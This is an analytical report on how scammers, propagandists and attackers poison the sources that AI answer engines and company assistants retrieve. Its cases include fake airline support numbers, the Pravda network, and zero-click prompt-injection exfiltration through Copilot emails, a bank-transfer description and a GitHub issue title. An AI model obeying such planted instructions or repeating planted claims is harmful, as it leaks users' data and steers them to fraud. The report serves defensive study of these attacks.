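In December 2025, the security company Aurascape described AI systems giving out scam phone numbers for Emirates and British Airways. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) had described a campaign with very similar methods and gave more detail about how the scammers spread their pages. Nobody has shown that the same people ran both campaigns.

The scammers start by writing short question-and-answer texts. Each question is one that a customer might type, such as how to reach an airline by phone, and the answer contains the scammers' number. Aurascape points out that a model can easily read and quote this format. The text is a planted claim because it contains no command to the model.

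They then put the text on websites that search engines already trust. Aurascape found PDFs and pieces of web pages on compromised government and university sites, and scam numbers in WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. ZeroFox found dozens of PDFs on a University of Michigan shared drive, all shared within the previous 24 hours, with false contact details for companies in several industries. Scammers may not have needed to break into some of these sites. ZeroFox advised site owners to add bot checks or logins to their upload pages, which suggests that scammers were using pages open to anyone.

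Scammers then repost the material on other sites. In the campaign that ZeroFox studied, they put it on Goodreads, a book-review site, and in long lists of links on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. ZeroFox thinks this was meant to help search engines find and index the pages. The copies also look like several independent sources that agree.

When a traveller asks for the number, the answer engine may fetch some of these pages. Google's AI Overviews returned several fraudulent numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions. It cited ten sources, including what appeared to be government and university websites, according to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*. Perplexity gave a scam number when asked for the "official" Emirates reservations line. It gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways, and described it as commonly used.

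Callers reach people who try to get their money and personal data. Aurascape's evidence shows that the scam reached AI answers, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

Aurascape also found answers that gave the airline's correct details but drew on pages containing scam numbers. Its lead researcher, Qi Deng, expects more of those pages to affect answers eventually. The finding also shows that a model can sometimes give the right number despite poisoned results. Counting poisoned sources will therefore give a higher figure than counting wrong answers.

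### Which report came first

ZeroFox published evidence of a planted number reaching an AI answer on 24 July 2025, in a bulletin that included a Google AI result repeating the number. This was about four and a half months before Aurascape reported what it believed was the first real-world campaign of this kind.

Ordinary users may have noticed even sooner. A Reddit user found a scam phone number for Southwest Airlines in AI Overviews months before a widely reported case in August 2025, according to Gizbot's *Fake Support Numbers Are Popping Up in AI Summaries*.

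Graphika found malicious PDFs on 14 websites that scammers had probably compromised, including local government and university sites. The PDFs targeted customers of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, some of whom were looking for a way to report an earlier fraud. One AI summary listed a scam phone number as a main contact for Apple Pay, among genuine advice. Graphika did not date its account, so its place in the chronology is unclear.

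### A cruise passenger and $768

The August 2025 case, reported in The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), is the best-documented example of harm. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real-estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number and called a number highlighted in AI Overviews. The person who answered knew the shuttle's price and its pick-up points in Venice. Rivlin gave his credit card details and agreed to pay $768. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and he cancelled the card and got them reversed.

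The only evidence linking the call to AI Overviews is Rivlin's memory. But the newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, who studies how consumers search, checked the number and found that both Google and ChatGPT gave it as a support line for other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. This makes Rivlin's account much more convincing than a complaint alone would be.

Scammers write on review sites and message boards that their number belongs to a company, and repeat it until search engines treat it as genuine. Blumenthal described the techniques as 30 years old. Nothing in the case shows that these scammers had AI systems in mind.

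Google told the newspaper that it had acted on several of the examples and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". Scam numbers were still appearing in AI Overviews seven months later, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026).

### Dark Sourcery, September 2026

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported a much larger operation. Their study Dark Sourcery, which Vigilance Security published, covers attacks on the customers of 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo.

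The researchers built a system that checked English-language answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, along with their sources. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), an answer counted as an attack if it contained a wrong phone number, web address or email address and relied on a source apparently created to spread false information. This definition measures reach and is fairly strict, because it excludes numbers that the model made up. The researchers also found tens of thousands of malicious pages, which are evidence of attempts.

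The figure of 374 brands shows how widely the scammers spread their efforts, but not how often a customer would see a false phone number, because a brand with one bad answer counts the same as one with hundreds.

Many of the planted texts concerned urgent problems that people are likely to call about without checking, such as a cancelled flight or a locked bank account. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) adds that some of the phone numbers contained emojis or unusual characters, which helped the numbers get past filters but still let AI engines read them.

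The call centres offer an ordinary service, such as changing a ticket, then charge far more than the official price. Some also demand card details, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026). A customer who overpays for a ticket change may think the airline is expensive and never report fraud.

The campaign was still adding thousands of posts a day when Globes reported on it in late September. Removing them doesn't always help, because cached copies continue to supply AI engines with the false details. OpenAI had described a similar delay in the cruise case, saying that many of the pages with the false number seemed to be gone but that ChatGPT's information could take time to update.

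Lasker and colleagues reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. That reply applied only to the programme, and Google had acted on fake numbers it learned of through the press. OpenAI closed the report, calling the results "not reproducible".

The researchers said that an attack did not appear every time they repeated a question, so a failure to reproduce it proves little. As an invented example, suppose a scam number appears in one answer in 50. Someone who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. If customers ask the question 100,000 times a month, about 2,000 answers will include it. Gizmodo failed to get a fake number in a quick test after Aurascape's report, but that result is weak evidence for the same reason.

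### From invented addresses to live phishing pages

Aurascape and the Dark Sourcery team showed that false answers exist, but neither reported how often they occur. Netcraft reported a rate for questions about login pages in June 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach accounts at several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, in wording close to customers' own.

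The four engines gave 2,905 responses with 20,706 links. Netcraft classed 0.28% of the links (about 58) as malicious, and these appeared in 1.7% of the responses (about 49). The average response had seven links, so a response with a malicious link usually had just one, among several safe ones. Perplexity returned the most malicious results.

The position of malicious links in an answer matters as well as their number. In one Copilot response, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Another engine, asked about Kohl's official website, recommended a fake Kohl's shop.

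The 1.7% figure measures how often a user would see a malicious link, and the 0.28% figure is closer to how often a click would lead to one. Suppose people ask a million such questions and choose links at random. At the 1% click rate that Pew Research Center found for links in Google's AI summaries, 28 people would reach a malicious page. If they click half the time, which seems more likely for someone trying to log in, 1,400 would. The real number also depends on which links come first and whether browsers block the page.

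Netcraft's earlier study found a different danger. In 2025, it asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 131 hostnames on 97 domains, a domain being a registered name such as example.com. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* gives this breakdown:

| What the model suggested | Domains |
| --- | --- |
| Domain belonging to the right brand | 64 |
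| Unregistered, parked or empty domain | 28 |
| Domain belonging to an unrelated business | 5 |

The last two rows make up the 34% of suggestions that were wrong. None of the domains in the table belonged to a phisher, but a criminal could register an unclaimed address that the model had invented and wait for visitors. That would exploit the model's mistake, so it wouldn't be retrieval poisoning.

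By 2026 the engines were linking to pages that criminals already controlled. This had happened before, as Netcraft's 2025 article includes a Perplexity answer that placed a live Wells Fargo phishing page, built with Google's free website tool, above the bank's real site. The fall from 34% to 0.28% between the two studies doesn't mean that AI systems became safer, because the studies used different methods. The earlier one counted each domain once and tested models without a browser, while the later one counted every link from products that search the web.

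Netcraft treats its 2026 results as confirmation that criminals are using GEO. The test showed which links were malicious, but not why the engines had chosen them. An ordinary phishing page, made without GEO, could have produced the same result, and the Fudan experiment that Netcraft cites can't settle whether criminals used GEO.

In another case from the 2025 article, an attacker created a fake interface to Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The interface sent payments to the attacker's own wallet, and the attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum posts and dozens of GitHub projects. At least five developers copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of having been written with AI coding tools. Netcraft considers this an attempt to poison coding assistants. But the same tutorials would persuade human programmers too, and using an AI tool doesn't mean that the tool suggested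 the code.

### Fake shops and missing brands

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers, as TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported. Some copied websites that well-known brands had closed. In *ChatGPT empoisonné*, Baba Aissa (2026) attributes one campaign partly to a famous brand's disappearance.

This resembles the tests with invented subjects, where planted pages did best because few other pages covered the question. After a shop closes its website, people may keep asking for the brand. A criminal then benefits from an established name without having to outrank the official site.

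Another test found a similar weakness in November. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy their products and whether they had regional websites. It checked 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

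Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment, and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of its answers that showed one.

These rates are much higher than Netcraft's 1.7%, but Podqi counted a broader range of sites, including sellers of knock-offs as well as shops that impersonated real or defunct retailers. Its questions were probably also harder. Small brands and questions about regional websites produced more risky results, and a small brand may have no regional website for the engine to find. The test is good evidence that shoppers see risky sites in AI answers, but its rates don't apply to shopping questions in general.

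### Mining malware, May 2026

In May, Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign that infected computers with cryptocurrency-mining software. The criminals imitated the websites of six free programs, including tools for checking hard drives and testing graphics cards. People who want these programs often own powerful graphics cards, which make mining profitable. Microsoft had linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March.

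The download contained the real program with a malicious file beside it. Opening the program also loaded that file, which quietly installed a legitimate remote-control tool. The criminals used the tool to install mining software, which stopped when the owner was using the computer heavily. They kept their remote access, and Microsoft warned that they could later use it to steal data or install ransomware.

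Most of Microsoft's account concerns manipulated search results, and its evidence about chatbots is more tentative. Microsoft cites reports from April that users "may have been directed" to the malicious sites by AI tools, and includes an example of a chatbot answer linking to the campaign's domains. Chatbots also appeared as a possible source of visits in records from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. Microsoft cautions that the example does not indicate a systemic problem with any AI service.

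This is reasonable evidence that malware reached AI answers. The malware also harmed the owners of infected computers, but Microsoft did not report how many infections, if any, began with a chatbot.

### Whether criminals were aiming at AI

Some criminals clearly write for AI systems, since the scam advertisement's hidden commands for an AI reviewer would otherwise make no sense. It is harder to tell whether fake support pages are written for AI systems, because they contain no such commands and search engines can use the same text.

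| Case | Strongest evidence | What the criminals were probably targeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's new feature, March 2024 | Reach | Ordinary search |
| ZeroFox, July 2025 | Reach | Search, possibly AI as well |
| Rivlin, August 2025 | Harm | Search and review sites |
| Aurascape, December 2025 | Reach | AI, according to Aurascape |
| Graphika, undated | Reach | Ordinary search |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Reach through chatbots | Ordinary search |
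| Ask Silver, June 2026 | Reach | Unclear |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Reach | Unclear |
| Dark Sourcery, September 2026 | Reach | AI, according to the researchers |
| Podqi, November 2026 | Reach | Unclear |

Aurascape and Dark Sourcery infer that the scammers were targeting AI answers mainly from how they wrote and placed their material. This evidence is fairly weak, because a question-and-answer page can also match what people type into an ordinary search engine, and a university's web address can help it rank there. Cyjax found the same approach in a campaign aimed at ordinary search. One fake Singapore Airlines page listed a scam phone number nine times, and the site linked to ten more fake help pages.

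ZeroFox offers another explanation for the scammers' choice of sites. It says models such as Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain, and so rate government and university pages as trustworthy. But AI Overviews finds pages using Google's ordinary ranking systems, and one of the Michigan PDFs was among the first results in ZeroFox's own search. The PDF could have reached the model just by ranking well. Stronger evidence that the scammers were targeting AI would be a group of pages that rank poorly in search but appear often in AI answers.

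The distinction may hardly matter to scammers, because those who already run fake support pages and a call centre pay nothing extra when an answer engine repeats their phone number. They also seem to spread a call centre's cost across brands, since they used one number for both Emirates and British Airways and another for several cruise lines.

### Uncounted losses

Aurascape, ZeroFox, Graphika and Netcraft all sell services related to these threats, so they benefit when customers take the threats seriously. That is reason to discount phrases such as "first real-world campaign", but not to dismiss the examples. Other people can check a fake phone number or a phishing page, and The Washington Post independently found the same kind of fraud.

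The choice of questions is a bigger problem for estimating a rate. Researchers ask about support numbers, login pages and shops because criminals are likely to target them. This is a sensible way to find fraud, but it can't show how common fraud is across all AI answers. Even on these topics, a fair estimate would have to weight each question by how often people ask it.

Losses are hard to count partly because no company in the chain has much reason to count them. When the Dark Sourcery researchers contacted some of the impersonated companies, most replied that the problem was not their responsibility because nobody had broken into their systems. Card companies also can't see the AI answer that preceded a disputed payment, and AI companies usually can't see the phone call that followed the answer.

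Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT Reportedly Cited Fraudulent Cruise Hotline* relies only on the news article about Rivlin's case. It lists $768 in fraudulent charges but omits that Rivlin got them reversed. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) has an AI-written summary that refers to "victims" who lost money, but the entry gives neither their number nor their total losses.

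## Political publishing aimed at AI answers

Since early 2025, researchers have argued that some political publishers write mainly for AI systems. The two main cases are a large network of pro-Russian sites and a smaller group of fake local newspapers in the United States. In both cases, researchers can show that chatbots cited the material, but they have to infer why it was published. A propaganda site that almost nobody visits has a less obvious purpose than a page with a scam phone number.

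### A network with hardly any readers

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Russian material. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, described the first five sites in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites in its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It found that the sites published nothing original, and that software copied articles from Russian state media and Telegram channels, then translated and posted them. *The Pravda Network*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

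The American Sunlight Project estimated the network's output by counting the articles that ten randomly chosen sites posted in 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 articles each, which the project scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half of the articles counted. It is also probably too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which posted 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

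That site had only 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers. The sites had no search box, and scrolling sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was automated. It called the technique "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text so that large language models will repeat it. It suggested that the operators might also want to saturate the web so that other publications cite their material, or to make people believe a claim by showing it to them in several places.

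Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The American Sunlight Project said that the network began in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in its report gives early 2022 as the founding date. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and use the names of Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). This suggests that the operators built at least part of the network for human readers.

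The closest thing to a statement of intent came from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025, he told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Russian propagandists were evidently discussing the idea, but Dougan is not known to operate Pravda.

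### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that the audit covered 15 false claims and that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

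Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each, half from Britain and half from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

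| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subject matter | 15 false claims | 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard's claims |
| Prompts | Full set not published | Neutral yes-or-no questions, with a request for sources |
| Main measure | Answer repeats the false claim | Answer confirms the false claim |
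| Result | 33% | 5% |

The style of the prompts could explain much of the gap. In a 2024 audit, according to Axios, NewsGuard tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from a "malign actor" who wanted disinformation. If NewsGuard used the same three styles in 2025, two thirds of its prompts pushed the chatbot towards a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social.

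Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 25% to leading ones and 70% to malicious ones. The same chatbot would score 33% on a test with all three styles in equal numbers and 5% on a test with only neutral questions.

Alyukov and colleagues' choice of questions probably lowered their average too. Three of the 13 questions covered well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. The timing may also have helped the chatbots, because the team reused five of NewsGuard's claims almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, and a chatbot with web search could have found the debunking.

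Scoring is harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for mixing claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. The second criticism doesn't fit well with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately. But without the scoring rules, outsiders can't check how NewsGuard handled borderline answers.

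The 33% figure is therefore more useful as a stress test, and the 5% figure is closer to what someone asking a neutral question would see. Neither measures the rate for ordinary political questions, because both teams started from known falsehoods.

The second study's averages were low, but the results also differed widely between products. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, and Grok-2 gave the other six. On three questions, including one about NATO facilities in Odesa, Copilot cited a Pravda site all eight times. Someone who asked Copilot one of those questions that day would almost certainly have seen the network's material.

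Gemini, by contrast, gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim but never cited Pravda. Those answers may have come from other sources or been generated without a source. Pravda only copies what others have published, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found the story elsewhere. For the same reason, NewsGuard's 33% is an uncertain measure of the network's influence.

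### Gaps in coverage and deliberate planting

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources have barely covered. The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not reported, whereas the researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across many kinds of question. Live tests with invented subjects showed a similar weakness on questions with few sources.

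This is good evidence about when Pravda's pages reach users, but weaker evidence about whether they were published to manipulate AI answers. A gap in coverage can explain why a search returned a Pravda page, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a publisher trying to poison retrieval would also succeed mostly where few other sources covered the topic. The test design also partly produced the pattern, because the researchers wrote five of their questions to match claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources.

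Their better argument is that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a publisher trying to exploit gaps would probably concentrate on obscure topics. But an operator whose software can copy an extra article at almost no cost has little reason to be selective. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign targeting particular gaps.

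Probably few people ask questions like whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, so the network would reach a small audience even if every chatbot cited it on those subjects.

### Propaganda in training data, 2026

The American Sunlight Project was mainly worried about the text that developers use to train models. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* examined this by searching Common Crawl, the public web archive. The archive held 37 articles from Pravda in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language pages a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 could therefore have learned very little from Pravda through Common Crawl. They more likely got the claims they repeated through retrieval or from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies.

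A page archived by Common Crawl doesn't necessarily become part of a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't usefully test for Pravda content.

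DFRLab still thinks Pravda's operators "almost certainly" want to shape AI answers. Its technical evidence is that the main site has a list of its pages and a settings file that make it easy for crawlers to copy. Ordinary websites provide both for search engines, so having them doesn't show which kind of crawler the operators had in mind.

Claims about Pravda have grown faster than the evidence of its purpose. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been" built for language models. Eight days later, NewsGuard wrote that it had "confirmed" this. NewsGuard also stated that 3.6 million articles from 2024 had become part of Western AI systems' outputs. That number matches the American Sunlight Project's rough estimate of how many articles the network publishes a year, and neither organisation counted how many of them any chatbot had used.

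### Fake local newspapers in 14 states

The American case has stronger evidence of intent. VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, found a network of fake local news sites promoting candidates before the November 2026 midterm elections. It first reported 37 sites in six states, and later said the operation covered at least 14 states and 460 pages (Johnson, 2026, *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*). The sites had names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Each state usually had five or six sites, some presented as news and others as opinion, and they cited one another.

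Two features suggest that the operators were writing for AI. First, the sites described a candidate hundreds of times as the stronger choice for voters who cared about a certain issue, changing only the issue and a few words each time. This would be tedious to read, but it closely matches a question someone might ask a chatbot. Second, every site's settings specifically allowed crawlers from major US AI companies, which many news publishers block.

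Fake local news is older than AI search. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 sites that mixed slanted political stories with local news and sports. Political groups could use the favourable stories in their campaign messages, so the sites were useful even if no AI system read them. The 2026 sites were much less carefully disguised as real newspapers. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

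VisionHeight focused on AI answers in Google search, but Perplexity was the only major AI product it had confirmed citing the network. Perplexity listed the Tarheel State Report as its first source. On 30 October, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up the sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

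In one test, NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. This is good evidence of reach, because ChatGPT used the planted site to support its recommendation. But NPR collected only about 40 answers, all about races where the network was active, so "half" doesn't apply to political questions in general. McCann may in fact have had the most detailed plan. The deception was in presenting campaign material as local journalism, and nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

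The operators are unknown. VisionHeight has not named any, and NPR couldn't reach them. Several groups that NPR contacted denied involvement or didn't reply. Ten of the sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race, and each of those candidates is also the only subject of a second site that publishes opinion articles, as Bot Mutiny reported. The wider group of 37 also promotes mostly Democrats. It is reasonable to guess from this that a Democratic supporter or consultant runs the sites, but it doesn't show that any candidate knew about them.

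Some political writers openly recommend publishing for AI. In *The Next Information War Is Already Here*, Robinson urges American progressives to produce more local stories because AI search is becoming a main way for people to understand political issues. Parents and union members who publish such stories under their own names would be doing honest GEO. Because advice like this is public, the fake newspapers' operators needed no specialist knowledge to get the idea of publishing for AI.

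### Telling the motives apart

Researchers have tried to infer the publisher's purpose from the pages, both for Pravda and for the scam pages in the Dark Sourcery study. Few readers and poor writing are consistent with pages meant for AI systems, but also with at least two other explanations.

One explanation is low-cost spam. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (March 2026) described a group of AI-written sites whose articles often made no sense. Their operators wanted quick advertising income, so they didn't need loyal readers or an AI audience. This explanation doesn't fit Pravda very well. Even at an assumed, generous rate of $10 per 1,000 visits, its US site would have earned less than $10 in December 2024. Advertising is also an unlikely reason to publish hundreds of endorsements in local elections.

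Alternatively, the operators may be trying to impress whoever pays them. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. A contractor could report sites for dozens of countries and millions of articles, even if nobody read them. Western warnings about infected chatbots would make the report more impressive. The contractor might also tell the sponsor that the articles were training AI without checking whether they were.

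Evidence is useful here only if one explanation makes it more likely than the others do. Low traffic therefore does little to separate them. These findings would do more:

| Evidence | Explanation it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Advertising income that covers the running costs | Search spam |
| Contracts that pay for the number of articles or sites | Inflated reports to sponsors |
| Records of operators testing chatbots, then rewriting pages | Deliberate targeting of AI |
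| Different text for AI crawlers and human visitors | Deliberate targeting of AI |
| Settings that name AI companies' crawlers | Deliberate targeting of AI, unless a website template included them |

The fake local newspapers meet the last test, and neither advertising spam nor ordinary campaigning easily explains their repetitive endorsements. A consultant could still have built them mainly to impress a client. Deliberate targeting by Pravda is plausible, but the public evidence fits inflated reporting about equally well.

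A site's design can also be evidence that it wasn't aimed at AI. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many Glassbridge pages load their text only after a browser runs a script, so Common Crawl saved them as empty pages. Someone writing mainly for AI crawlers would probably have noticed the problem.

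## Company document stores and AI assistants that act

A company's internal assistant reads private emails, contracts and support tickets, and it may also be able to send messages, run code or make payments. A successful attack could therefore do far more damage than a wrong phone number in an AI answer. Outsiders also can't inspect these documents as they can the pages that scammers and political publishers post on the open web. Public evidence of criminal success is limited. As of early December 2026, there is one well-documented attack through a ticket, along with some poisoned emails that nobody has linked to a loss. No public report confirms that a criminal stole a company's documents by poisoning what its assistant read.

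### What an attacker needs

The attacker needs a way to get text into the store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou and colleagues) assumes they have one. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes what an attacker can do against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email, documents and chats. The attacker has no account at the company and can't question Copilot. They can only send an email that looks harmless enough to get past the spam filter.

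An employee must then ask something that makes the assistant fetch that email. An attack emailed to one employee depends on what that person asks, whereas any of millions of users might retrieve a poisoned web page. But some everyday requests, such as one to summarise recent emails, will bring in a new message whatever its subject, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the employee's wording.

To steal data or money, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. A fake support number only has to appear in an answer that a user sees. But an employee who sees a confidential memo in Copilot's answer already had permission to read it, so nothing has leaked until a copy reaches the attacker. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and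 a means of sending data out. He had already seen this kind of theft demonstrated in a dozen products.

A planted claim, such as false bank details for a supplier, can work without a technical channel out of the company because an employee sends the money. The attacker still has to get past the company's payment checks, as in any invoice fraud.

### EchoLeak, June 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could take data from Copilot by sending a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

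The email contained instructions to Copilot, phrased as a normal business request so that Microsoft's filter for injected commands would miss them. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, Copilot could fetch the email together with internal material and follow the instructions. Its answer then included an image whose web address contained confidential details. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and a trusted Microsoft service passed the details to the attacker. This is called a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

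The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could read on the employee's behalf, which SiliconANGLE (2025) says could include internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had begun work on a fix by April and completed it on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers. It also said that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

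EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because researchers are the only people known to have carried out the attack. It did target a real product, and Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Those scores measure how much damage the flaw could do, not whether anyone has used it.

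### New exits in 2026

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team went back to Copilot. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on it. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that each one started with an unread email and an ordinary work question, as EchoLeak had. They differed in how the data got out:

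- Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with the data, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, from a test environment that should have had no network access.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September and the other two in mid-November, so the code flaw remained unfixed for at least four weeks after Cato reported it, and the others for at least 11 weeks. Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft's filter for injected commands stopped none of the three attacks. Cato's team wrote that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

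Blocking the routes by which data can leak is hard in other products too. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an attack on Rovo, an assistant for workplace software. PromptArmor got it to leak tickets and internal documents even where the organisation had restricted Rovo's web searches.

Getting text to an AI assistant can cost very little. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), of the company Blue41, tested an attack on the Dutch digital bank's assistant that began with a transfer of €0.02 to a customer. The sender chooses the description on a bank transfer, and this one contained instructions to the assistant. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and could then deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own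 app. The attack relied on the customer to act on the message, so no data had to leave the system at that stage.

### A poisoned ticket, February 2026

The clearest malicious case involves Cline, a free AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The agent had broad permissions. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited the agent until 9 February 2026. Khan tested this on a copy of the project.

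On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token, a kind of password for releasing software, to publish an altered version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traced the attack to a single GitHub report whose title contained commands to the AI agent. Installing the altered version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The advisory in the OSV (2026) database of software flaws describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious, and records no other change to the program. Cline's maintainers released a corrected version about eight hours after the altered one.

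This attack did harm as well as reaching developers, because the project lost a secret token and developers got powerful software they hadn't asked for. The harm could have been much worse if the attacker had installed a different program. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since one developer can download a program several times and automated systems download it too.

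The attacker could set off the attack just by filing a report, because the agent read new reports as part of its job. Unusually, no employee had to ask a question first.

| Case | How text got in | What made the assistant read it | How the attacker gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
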